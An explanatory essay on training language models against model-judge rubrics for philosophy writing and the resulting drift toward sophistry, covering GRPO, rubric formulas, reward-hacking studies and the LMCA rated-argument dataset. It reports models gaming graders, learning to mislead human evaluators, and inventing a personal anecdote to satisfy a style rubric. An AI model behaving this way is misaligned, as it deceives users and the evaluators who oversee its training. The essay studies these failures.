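# Training models to write philosophy against model graders, and the drift toward sophistry

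## Sound arguments, convincing arguments and trained models

Developers train language models partly on grades. The model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics or programming, the score can come from a check against a known result. A philosophical essay allows no such check, so a second language model can grade it. That grade reflects how good the argument looks to the second model. A model trained long enough on such grades may therefore write more and more sophistry, meaning arguments that look better than they are. Most measurements of this effect come from medicine, science, reading comprehension and programming, so any conclusion about philosophy is an inference from other fields.

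### Valid, sound and persuasive

An argument offers premises in support of a conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, if all toasters are gold and everything gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but unsound because its premises are false.

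A bad argument can also have a true conclusion. During John Paul II's papacy, someone could have argued that all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, and therefore John Paul II is a pope. Every line was true, but the same form of reasoning would prove that the Earth is a basketball, since all basketballs are round and so is the Earth. A grader who believes the conclusion therefore still has to check whether the premises support it, and finding a flaw in the argument does not refute the conclusion.

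Much philosophical argument works by analogy, thought experiment, or weighing competing considerations rather than by deduction. Stanford University's teaching page *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* distinguishes deductive arguments from inductive ones, whose premises provide only some grounds for the conclusion. Strictly speaking, "valid" and "sound" apply only to deductive arguments. In a looser sense, which suits philosophy better, an argument is sound if its premises are true and give the conclusion real support.

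An argument persuades a reader to the extent that the reader accepts it, or at least rates it highly. The same argument can persuade one reader and not another, but its soundness doesn't depend on who reads it.

An argument can persuade without being sound if a word changes its meaning partway through. Philosophers call this equivocation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example: death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, therefore death is happiness. "End" first means stopping and then means purpose. Hardly anyone is fooled by this argument, because the conclusion is absurd and the two uses are side by side. People are fooled by the argument that everyone acts on their own desires, acting on your own desires is selfish, and so everyone is always selfish. Here "own desires" first means any desires a person has, including the desire to help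 a stranger, and then means desires for their own benefit. The shift is even harder to see when the two uses are ten pages apart.

### Sophistry, ancient and modern

The sophists were professional teachers who toured the Greek cities in the fifth century BCE and taught mainly public speaking and how to succeed in life. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates gets the orator Gorgias to agree that a trained speaker will be more convincing about health than a doctor, though only to people who know no medicine. Plato's *Republic* compares the sophist to the keeper of a "great strong beast" who learns over time which sounds soothe it and which enrage it, calls whatever pleases it good, and teaches the result as wisdom. This fairly describes training on approval, with the grader in the place of the beast. Aristotle, in *On Sophistical Refutations*, called the sophist's art "the semblance of wisdom without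 the reality" and listed thirteen ways of seeming to refute someone, including ambiguity. He also observed that a sophistical refutation works only relative to a particular person, the one who missed the ambiguity. The historical sophists deserved a better reputation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011), Plato portrayed them mostly as charlatans to set Socrates apart from them, and the modern sense of the word comes from that hostile portrait.

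Clark and Bringsjord (2024), in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, define sophistry as reasoning that is both persuasive and logically invalid. Their longer account also includes arguments with false premises. It requires the persuader to know that the argument is faulty, or may well be, and to have a view of what the audience believes now and will believe afterwards. This account fits the program they describe, the "lying machine" of 2010, which stores its claims about the world separately from its model of the audience. The program uses a psychological theory of human reasoning to predict where the audience will make mistakes, and builds arguments that exploit them.

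The definition fits a trained language model less well. The first problem is that it requires a sophistical argument to be invalid. An argument that assumes its own conclusion is valid, since a statement always follows from itself, yet textbooks list begging the question as a fallacy. A valid argument can also mislead as much as an invalid one if nobody notices that a premise is false. Aristotle already counted some valid arguments as sophistical, along with arguments from premises that only appear to be generally accepted.

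A definition of sophistry that requires the arguer to know the argument is bad would be very hard to apply to trained models. Training pushes a model toward whatever earned high scores, whether or not anything inside the model represents the argument as bad, and an outside observer often can't tell whether anything does. We can avoid this problem by defining sophistry more widely, as argument that convinces its audience without being sound, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

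The wider sense also covers a sincere philosopher who makes a mistake and convinces colleagues, and it would be unfair to call that person a sophist. With trained models, though, what matters is whether training raises the proportion of convincing bad arguments, since every writer produces some.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. The model, which researchers call the policy, receives a prompt such as "Is it ever right to break a promise to the dead?" and writes several answers. Each answer receives a reward, a number that doesn't include the reasons for the score. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, so that answers resembling the better-scoring ones become more probable, and moves on to the next prompt.

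The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares possible sources of the reward score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against those predictions because asking a person about every answer would take far too long. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the grader is a language model, called a model judge or, in some papers, a verifier.

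A simpler check is available where there is ground truth, meaning a correct answer that someone knows independently of the grader, so that anyone can test the grader's verdicts against it. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them. But as Wang and colleagues point out, a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a careful derivation and to a fabricated one that happens to reach the right answer. The pope argument has the same problem. Even this limited check is rarely possible in philosophy, because there is rarely a final answer to check.

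A model judge asked only "how good is this?" gives a general impression. To make the grade more explicit, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that usually carry different weights. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the judge marks each criterion as satisfied or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria satisfied. A rubric for philosophy essays might include "defines its central terms" or "answers the strongest objection to its thesis".

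All of these scores are proxy rewards, numbers that training maximizes in place of the quality the developers want. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three layers that people often treat as one thing when they talk about "feedback". The first is what the developers want, such as correct answers. The second is the verdicts of human evaluators, who work under time limits, miss subtle errors and tend to approve of assertive or long answers. The third is an automatic score that imitates those verdicts and so reproduces the evaluators' weaknesses. Wang and colleagues add that when the judge is a model, training aims at that one model's approximation of human values and also takes on its blind spots.

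Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In machine learning this is called reward hacking, where the proxy reward goes up while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the answer contains. This trick is much easier to learn than clear thinking about medicine, and it also earns reward. *Rubric Dropout* also explains why the policy keeps using this trick. If the same criterion earns the same credit at every step, each step reinforces the shortcut.

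*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the idea more precise by treating a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's bias and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average contribution of bias but not average true quality. By this definition, a policy that is still improving is not hacking, even if it is also learning habits that merely please the judge. Those habits may not become visible until true quality stops improving. The three parts also can't be separated by looking at a score, because true quality is not directly observable.

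### Intention, flattery and style

Sophistry is the kind of reward hacking that works by convincing someone, but there are other kinds. Wen and colleagues list a simulated boat that collected points by circling and hitting the same target, and a summarizer that scored well on an automatic measure with barely readable text. Anyone who looks at either can see at once that something has gone wrong.

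An argument can fool a model judge during training yet convince no human reader. Wen and colleagues regard such hacks as less harmful, because people who recognize bad output can reject it. Misleading people is also harder for the policy to learn, since it trains on the automatic score and not on human verdicts. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether tricks that work on a model judge also work on people.

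Wen and colleagues also distinguish intended from unintended sophistry. Sophistry is intended when researchers set out to produce misleading behavior by instructing a model to deceive, training it on examples of such behavior, or designing a reward with a known flaw. The lying machine is another example. Sophistry is unintended when developers use ordinary data, ordinary prompts and a reward they believe is reasonable, but the model still produces misleading arguments. Wen and colleagues named this "U-Sophistry" in an experiment with human evaluators. Deliberately trained examples are easier to study, but they may be poor guides to unintended sophistry. A detection method that had identified one deliberately trained model almost perfectly did no better than chance on the unintended kind.

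Sophistry is different from flattery. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users that they are right, or praises their work, because agreement earns approval. A flattering answer may contain no argument at all. Sophistry can also persuade people to give up a correct belief, rather than confirm what they already think. Plato's beast-keeper is closer to the flatterer, since he teaches the crowd its own opinions. Wang and colleagues likewise class sycophancy, padding and fancy formatting as exploits of surface features, and put fabricated chains of reasoning in a separate class. Sycophancy and sophistry can occur together, as when a model invents a clever argument for whatever the user already thinks.

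Some changes that raise an essay's score also improve the essay. Stating the thesis early and using terms consistently will please most graders, and should. These changes also make errors easier to find, because a reader who understands exactly what a premise means is better able to reject it. Polish is less clearly an improvement. If fluent prose makes readers more likely to accept both sound and unsound arguments, they become worse at telling the two apart, even though nobody has constructed a deceptive argument. A change of style is therefore harmless if evaluators catch bad arguments at least as well as before.

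### Three signs of drift

Repeated measurements during training would show a drift toward sophistry if the grader's scores rose, quality judged independently of the grader did not improve, and evaluators accepted a larger share of bad arguments than before.

Successful training also raises scores, so rising scores alone don't indicate a problem. Rising scores with flat quality indicate reward hacking, but the model could just be adding padding, which the grader rewards and no careful reader would mistake for an argument. The third measurement identifies cases where bad arguments have become more convincing. If a model simply writes more bad arguments, evaluators will accept more of them in total even if they are no easier to fool. To avoid this problem, Wen and colleagues measured the false positive rate, the proportion of wrong answers that human evaluators judged to be right, and calculated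 it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

Yang and colleagues tracked similar quantities with models as the evaluators. They trained a policy on medical questions with a cheap judge and had a stronger model from another developer grade the same answers every 20 steps. The cheap judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31% and then declined. The "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the cheap judge marked as satisfied and the stronger one rejected, also grew. This is similar to the third sign but not the same, because the fraction appears to be a share of all criteria, both met and unmet. It can therefore grow either because the answers got worse or because the judge became easier to fool.

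Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge is not ground truth either. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge would move its whole curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They concede that a stronger judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce the same pattern, but they use other evidence to argue that this is unlikely. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter reference, a panel of three leading models from different families that must all agree on each criterion. The training judge and the panel apply the same rubric, so any gap between their scores comes from the judging, and the comparison cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

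For a philosophy essay, the independent judgment would have to come from experts or stronger models, and neither would have an answer key to check against. If the grader's scores diverge from such a judge's, that is good evidence that something has gone wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the essays are improving, because an argument that fools both raises both scores, just as a better argument would.

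## How a grade becomes a training signal

When a model writes an essay on the earlier question of whether it is ever right to break a promise to the dead, a bad argument can be favored or penalized at several points between the judge's verdict and the policy update.

Much of the work on rubrics uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to turn grades into adjustments to the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the procedure.

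### One training step

The policy writes with some randomness, so its essays on the same prompt differ. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* both collected 16 answers per prompt. In the second paper, the policy received only the prompt while the judge also received the rubric, so the policy could learn the criteria only through its scores.

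A score doesn't mean much by itself. An essay that scores 0.8 is worth imitating if the policy's other essays on the prompt scored around 0.6, but not if they scored around 0.9. GRPO therefore compares each essay with the rest of its group. As *FIPO* (2026) describes it, the program subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

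Here $r_i$ is the reward of essay $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the essay's advantage. Training makes the model more likely to write an essay with a positive advantage and less likely to write one with a negative advantage.

Training uses only the differences between scores within the group, so a judge that scores every essay 0.2 too high does no harm. But overlooking a flaw that only some of the essays have does harm, because those essays then score too high relative to the rest. If all 16 essays get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

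GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an essay the same advantage, whatever it contributed to the result, as *FIPO* points out. If an essay wins because it has a clear opening and a good reply to an objection, a sentence where a key term changes meaning gets the same boost as the opening. Over thousands of essays this should partly average out, since habits that don't affect scores will appear in losing essays about as often as in winning ones. But the effect won't average out for habits that raise scores, including the use of convincing fallacies.

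Two things restrain the adjustment. The program limits how far a single step can change the probability of any token. It also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this training began. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the overall goal as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \cdot \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

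The first part is the average reward for answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the policy and the reference model distribute probability over possible texts, and is zero when the two distributions are identical. $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* set it at 0.01. Some developers remove the penalty entirely. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) did this so that its policy would explore more.

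The penalty measures distance from the starting model, not quality. Gibberish incurs a large penalty because the starting model would almost never write it. But the starting model learned from human prose, so it presumably already writes some fluent essays in which a term changes meaning. The policy can probably write more of those with little penalty.

### Reward models, comparisons and rubrics

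So far the grade has just been a number. Developers get that number in different ways.

One way is to fit a reward model to preferences. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each text a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often an evaluator prefers one text to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) did this for writing tasks without asking anyone to choose. It treated a response to the full set of instructions as the preferred text and a response to only some of them as the rejected text. The reward model then supplied the rewards for GRPO on writing requests. Pairs like these train a reward model to judge how well a text follows its instructions, which is different from whether its argument works.

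A judge can also compare two essays and pick the better one. To get a number for each essay, the program can match the essays in a group against each other and count wins. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses a tournament within each group to reward long-form writing, and researchers have also used one to reward moral arguments. Comparing two essays is often easier than placing one on a scale, but a tournament always has a winner, even when every essay in it is bad. The result also depends on the judge's criteria. *Tournament-GRPO* has a model write five to seven criteria for each query, all of them about coverage, depth, citations, fit to the instructions or communication, and none directly about whether the conclusion follows.

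With a weighted rubric, the reward comes from a formula, which *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives in this form:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. An answer earns $|w_k|$ for each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids. Dividing the sum of these points by the sum of all the $|w_k|$ gives a reward between 0 and 1.

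The judge in that project received the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric at once, and had to return an explanation and a yes or no for every criterion. If a criterion had several parts, the judge was told to answer yes only if all of them held. The formula uses the yes or no and ignores the explanation, so even if the judge explains a fallacy accurately, the policy receives only a slightly lower number.

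### An invented example

In a small invented rubric for the question about promises to the dead, an essay earns +2 each for stating its thesis, giving two reasons, raising a serious objection, and answering it. It gets −2 for equivocating on a key term. The total weight is 10.

Essay A argues that it is sometimes right to break a promise to the dead, because more important duties can override promises to living people, and because keeping a promise to the dead can burden a living person far too much. We will assume that this argument is sound. The essay raises no objections to it.

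Essay B says that it is never right. It argues that we wrong people when we act against their interests, and that the dead still have interests because things they wanted can still happen or fail to happen. It also gives a second reason and answers a serious objection. But "interests" first means what is good for a person and then what the person wanted, and the argument works only if the word means the same thing both times.

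| Criterion | Weight | Essay A | Essay B, judge notices | Essay B, judge misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States its thesis | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives two reasons | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Raises a serious objection | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Answers the objection | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Equivocates on a key term | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Essay B comes out ahead whether or not the judge notices its equivocation, but noticing halves its advantage. If the judge misses the equivocation, the average of the two rewards is 0.8, and subtracting it leaves Essay A with −0.2 and Essay B with +0.2. If the judge notices, the average is 0.7 and the figures are −0.1 and +0.1.

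GRPO's division by the standard deviation then removes even that difference. With two essays, each score always lies one standard deviation from the average, so the final advantages are −1 and +1, and the policy receives the same training signal, whether or not the judge caught the equivocation.

In a larger group, it can matter whether the judge notices the equivocation. A group of four might also include Essay C, which is sound and also raises and answers an objection (1.0), and Essay D, which only states a thesis (0.4). If the judge notices the equivocation, Essay B is 0.1 above the group's average and Essay C is 0.3 above it, so training favors C over B. If the judge misses it, both are 0.25 above average and training favors them equally. This difference depends on the policy having written an essay like C, and even when the judge notices the equivocation, Essay B stays above average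 and Essay A below it.

Raising the weight on equivocation would put Essay A ahead only if the judge caught the equivocation in Essay B. With a weight of $p$ instead of 2, Essay A would score $(4+p)/(8+p)$ and a correctly graded Essay B would score $8/(8+p)$, so Essay A would win once $p$ was greater than 4. A weight that high seems reasonable for a fallacy on which the whole argument rests. But if the judge misses the equivocation, Essay B still scores 1.0 and Essay A still scores less, however large $p$ is.

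The rubric rewards raising and answering an objection, which is good philosophical practice, and a teacher might well find Essay B more promising than Essay A. The problem is that adding up the points lets other virtues make up for a broken argument. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to summed points for a related reason, that different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. On the invented rubric, Essay A scores 0.6, and so does an essay that equivocates and leaves its objection unanswered, even when the judge notices both faults.

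Real rubrics can be more lopsided than this invented one, which gives 80% of its weight to things an essay should contain. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* analyzed, such things got 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to checking correctness or to things that should not appear.

Developers can combine verdicts in other ways. Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, leaving the judge to decide how much each criterion counted. In their experiments this worked better overall than adding up verdicts with fixed weights, though it makes the reward harder to inspect. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used a veto, where one serious failure cancels all the other points. A veto on equivocation would give Essay B a reward of 0 if the judge noticed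 the shift, but still 1.0 if it didn't. Huang and colleagues applied their veto to self-praise and to opening praise of the user's question, which are both much easier to spot than a word that changes its meaning.

### Where rubric rewards came from

Training on written criteria goes back at least to Constitutional AI in 2022, which used a fixed list of principles to guide a model's feedback on another model's answers. Shan and Shao trace this approach to Rule Based Rewards in 2024, which turned written rules directly into rewards for safe behavior. Principles of this kind apply to every prompt. The next change was to write separate criteria for each prompt. Researchers had already done this to test models, as in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

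In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues brought prompt-specific rubrics into GRPO for medicine and science. They had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, usually from a reference answer in the dataset that the models could treat as correct. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, then judged the policy's answers. The best version beat training on a plain 1-to-10 grade by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Some of the larger gain may come from training on a task similar to the test, since HealthBench also grades by rubric. The smaller gain is harder to explain that way, because the science test has an answer key.

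In a separate set of their medical runs, policies scored 35.9% on HealthBench when models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, 32.0% when models wrote them without reference answers, and 34.8% when people wrote them. This suggests that models can write good criteria when they have a good answer to work from. A contested philosophical question has no agreed answer, so a model writing a rubric for it would be closer to the condition without reference answers.

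The other result is that leaving out criteria that describe mistakes, which Gunjal and colleagues call pitfalls, didn't change the score of 37.2%. They suggest that good pitfall criteria are hard for a model to write because it has to predict how answers will go wrong. For example, "equivocates on a key term" is easy to write, but a criterion that named the term would be much more useful, and writing it would require foreseeing the particular bad argument before any policy had produced it.

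In the same month, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) extended the approach to ordinary requests. A model wrote yes-or-no checklists for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. The judge scored each item from 0 to 100, and the project averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. It took two answers to each instruction, marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained the policy directly on those preferences instead of using GRPO.

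One comparison in that project isolates the effect of the checklist by using the same judge with and without one. On a test of following detailed instructions, the model scored 78.1% before training. Training on the judge's overall impression lowered this to 76.1%, while training on its checklist scores raised it to 84.1%. The written criteria clearly helped on this test, but instructions can specify what counts as success, such as mentioning three cities, whereas nobody can list in advance what would make an argument about promises to the dead succeed. One of the reward models in the comparison did much better than checklists on a test of general conversation, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result.

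### How far they reach into essays and the humanities

The number of rubrics grew quickly during 2026, mostly because models wrote them. *RubricHub* (2026) generated about 110,000 across several domains, and *ARES* (2026) produced 100,000 questions with weighted rubrics from raw documents in ten domains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained separate policies on the medical, writing and dialogue parts of RubricHub. Rubrics have also spread to subjects with answer keys. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some projects use them in mathematics to penalize faulty reasoning that a check on the final answer would miss.

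Several projects apply the method to writing. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a judge gives points on each item of a rubric made for the task, and the reward is the fraction of available points earned. *R2-Write* (2026) uses rubrics for stories and reports. Three human experts reviewed its judges' grades on 100 cases and agreed with them about 90% of the time. But they were deciding whether to accept a grade and its reasoning, which is an easier test for the judge than having experts grade the texts themselves first. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) comes close to philosophy teaching, but its policy writes feedback on students' essays, and the rubric is used to grade that feedback.

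Huang and colleagues built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics and reported an average gain of 5.2 percentage points on open-ended tests, "especially humanities-centric tasks". But the tests cover creative writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions, and none of them measures whether an argument is sound. The biggest gains came in creative writing and emotional intelligence. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) later tested the same model and found gains on open-ended writing but losses on following instructions. The published training sets contain little philosophy. The closest topic in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data is medical ethics, with 377 of 20,166 questions.

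One of Huang and colleagues' rubrics, meant for creative and empathetic answers, has a criterion called "Compositional Excellence", which gives a single score for logical coherence, sophisticated language and "rhetorical artistry". If developers reused this criterion for philosophy, an essay could make up for weak logic with good rhetoric, and the score wouldn't show it.

Their sample outputs include a similar case. When asked when it had felt most alive, the original model answered that it had no personal experiences, while the version trained for style described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The invented trek fits the style rubric printed alongside, which ranks authenticity of style above technical correctness. This is one hand-picked example, and a reader might take it as fiction. But a philosophy rubric that rewarded a confident and personal voice could encourage made-up evidence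 in the same way.

A more promising way to write a philosophy rubric would be to start from a philosopher's own grades. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tried something like this with short stories, using a model to derive a rubric from an expert evaluator's scores that was simple enough for a weaker model to apply. A philosophy rubric made this way might capture quite well what the philosopher cares about, but the weaker model would still have to judge whether a key term had changed its meaning within an essay.

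## Which bad arguments model judges accept

Testing whether model judges notice such faults requires arguments that people have already judged carefully. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected arguments about philosophy and neighboring subjects, rated them by hand, and compared their ratings with those of language models. They later named the dataset LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). This comparison comes close to directly measuring how well models grade philosophy, although the dataset contains short objections rather than essays.

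### Positions and critiques

Each item in LMCA pairs a position, usually a short text defending a claim, with a critique, a short argument against it. The positions cover ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics, AI safety and a few other subjects. Of the positions, 168 come from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Models wrote most of the text of another 68. The 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, and models wrote 478 of those critiques. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.

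Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how much it would weaken the position if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how fully the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes, so a product of 0.25 means a reader who had fully accepted the position should lose a quarter of their confidence in it.

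The rubric's example shows why raters need to score both strength and centrality. A position argues that AI systems can remember everything, which makes them potentially very dangerous. The critique describes an agent that remembers a great deal and is harmless. If this counterexample works, it refutes the claim that such a memory always makes an agent dangerous, so the critique scores fairly high on strength. But the position claimed only that the danger was possible, so centrality is very low, and so is the product of the two scores. This mistake closely resembles equivocation, because the critique replaces the position's claim with a stronger one that is easier to attack.

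Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can determine what it means, and dead weight is the share of the text that adds nothing to the argument. "Single issue" is whether the critique sticks to one objection. For the last dimension, an overall rating, raters start from the product of strength and centrality and then adjust for insight, clarity and errors. Good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6.

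Multiplying by strength avoids the main problem with the invented rubric for promises to the dead, where points for structure made up for a broken argument. If strength is near zero, the product is too, and good writing can add only a little. But the method works only if the rater judges strength correctly.

The rubric also gives little or no credit for several kinds of weak objection. A critique of dualism gets no credit for pointing out that most philosophers reject it. A general complaint that the position "does not justify its claims" usually gets none either, and the same goes for a remark so obvious that anyone holding the position would already have allowed for it. When a position has several plausible readings, raters give most weight to the one on which the critique is weakest. These rules provide a useful list of bad critiques that a judge might accept, but Cooper and colleagues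 did not measure how often models accept each kind.

### How far the experts agreed

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five other people rated smaller shares. A model's score on LMCA therefore mostly reflects its agreement with one careful researcher. Rating a short critique of a short position took about 5 to 15 minutes. Except in some early ratings, raters could not see where a critique came from, though they could often tell when a model had written it.

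When two raters differed widely, they discussed the case. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating, but the dataset also keeps the old one. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from the strongest model judges' ratings. This may have pulled the reference ratings slightly toward the models', though on a test subset, a second look seemed to help much more than seeing the models' verdicts did.

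That subset contained 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing each other's scores. They then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their disagreements, under instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Before the discussion, the raters' average distances from the eventual consensus ranged from 0.081 to 0.127, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. Afterwards they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away. The raters were closer partly because their own scores went into the consensus and GPT-5's did not.

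Cooper and a second expert, Caspar Oesterheld, both rated 209 of the critiques, which allows a comparison without this problem. Oesterheld's ratings were clearly closer to Cooper's than those of the best model, GPT-5, but not by a huge margin. They differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208.

Cooper's first ratings on the test subset were 0.123 away from the consensus. Rechecking them, before any discussion, reduced the gap to 0.077. This is encouraging for LMCA, which records many such rechecks, but human evaluators who grade for training usually work under time pressure and seldom get to recheck their ratings.

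Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was over a critique of the view that poverty doesn't reduce anyone's freedom because only interference by other people can. The critique compares a person born without legs to a person whose government removes their legs at birth. Both live with the same limitation for nearly their whole lives, so it seems odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. The four overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, largely because the raters had different intuitions about the comparison, so a rating of 0.6 from a model judge couldn't be called an error.

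Differences in how raters interpreted the critiques caused more trouble than differences in their intuitions. Cooper and colleagues found that model-written critiques sometimes open with a correct point and then continue in a way that suggests a misunderstanding of it. Raters disagreed about how much credit the opening deserved. A reader who already knows the good objection can easily read it into a vague sentence, so a vague critique may get credit for an argument the reader supplied. Human graders have this weakness as much as model judges do.

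Good and bad critiques in LMCA also differ in ways unrelated to reasoning, according to the paper. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a judge could do quite well just by recognizing the researchers' style. Relatively few positions have both good and bad critiques, which makes comparisons between critiques of the same position noisier.

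### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Philosophers often hold that no set of purely factual premises can establish a moral conclusion, and the position offers a counterexample with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
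3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. Its author says both premises are factual, since one reports what somebody believes and the other is about whether certain beliefs are true. But the conclusion is a moral claim.

One critique grants that the argument is valid but objects that Premise 1 already contains an "ought". The objection fails because the word appears only inside a report of Aunt Dahlia's opinion. In the same way, we can say that Aunt Dahlia believes the house is haunted without saying whether there are ghosts. Someone who thinks morality is an illusion could accept Premise 1, because it only describes what Aunt Dahlia thinks.

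A better critique in the dataset attacks Premise 2. The argument works only if "everything Aunt Dahlia believes" includes her moral beliefs. Premise 2 then implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. If we limit Premise 2 to her factual beliefs, it stops being a moral claim, but the conclusion no longer follows. The person who thinks morality is an illusion and accepts Premise 1 therefore has to reject Premise 2.

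Three experts rated both critiques. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's leading models in mid-2025, rated the bad one as follows:

| Dimension | Attack on Premise 1, experts | Attack on Premise 1, Opus 4 | Attack on Premise 2, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
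| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1 |

Opus 4 matched the experts exactly on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue, which a grader can judge without working out whether the objection succeeds. Its errors were in strength and correctness, which require checking the reasoning, and they also affected the overall rating.

If a developer had ignored the overall rating and averaged the other six dimensions, scoring less dead weight as better, this worthless critique would have received 0.67 from Cooper's ratings and 0.98 from Opus 4's. So an additive rubric would have rewarded the critique fairly well even with an expert applying it.

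The bad critique looks right for several reasons. Attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is" often hide a moral claim in a premise, and the standard reply is to point it out. The bad critique has the same form as that reply, and the word it points to does appear in the argument. It also reaches the same verdict as the better critique, that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought".

Opus 4's written reasoning included the fact that defeats the critique, which is that Premise 1 describes what someone believes. It even called the premise "grammatically descriptive". It still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", and described this as a well-known fallacy. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced a score, but the model evidently had the relevant observation available when it diagnosed the familiar fallacy.

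The example was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset, so it is a poor guide to how large the model's errors usually were. But Cooper and colleagues call it a fairly typical failure in that the model reached a wrong verdict without much thought. Showing models a few rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some, but not all, of these failures.

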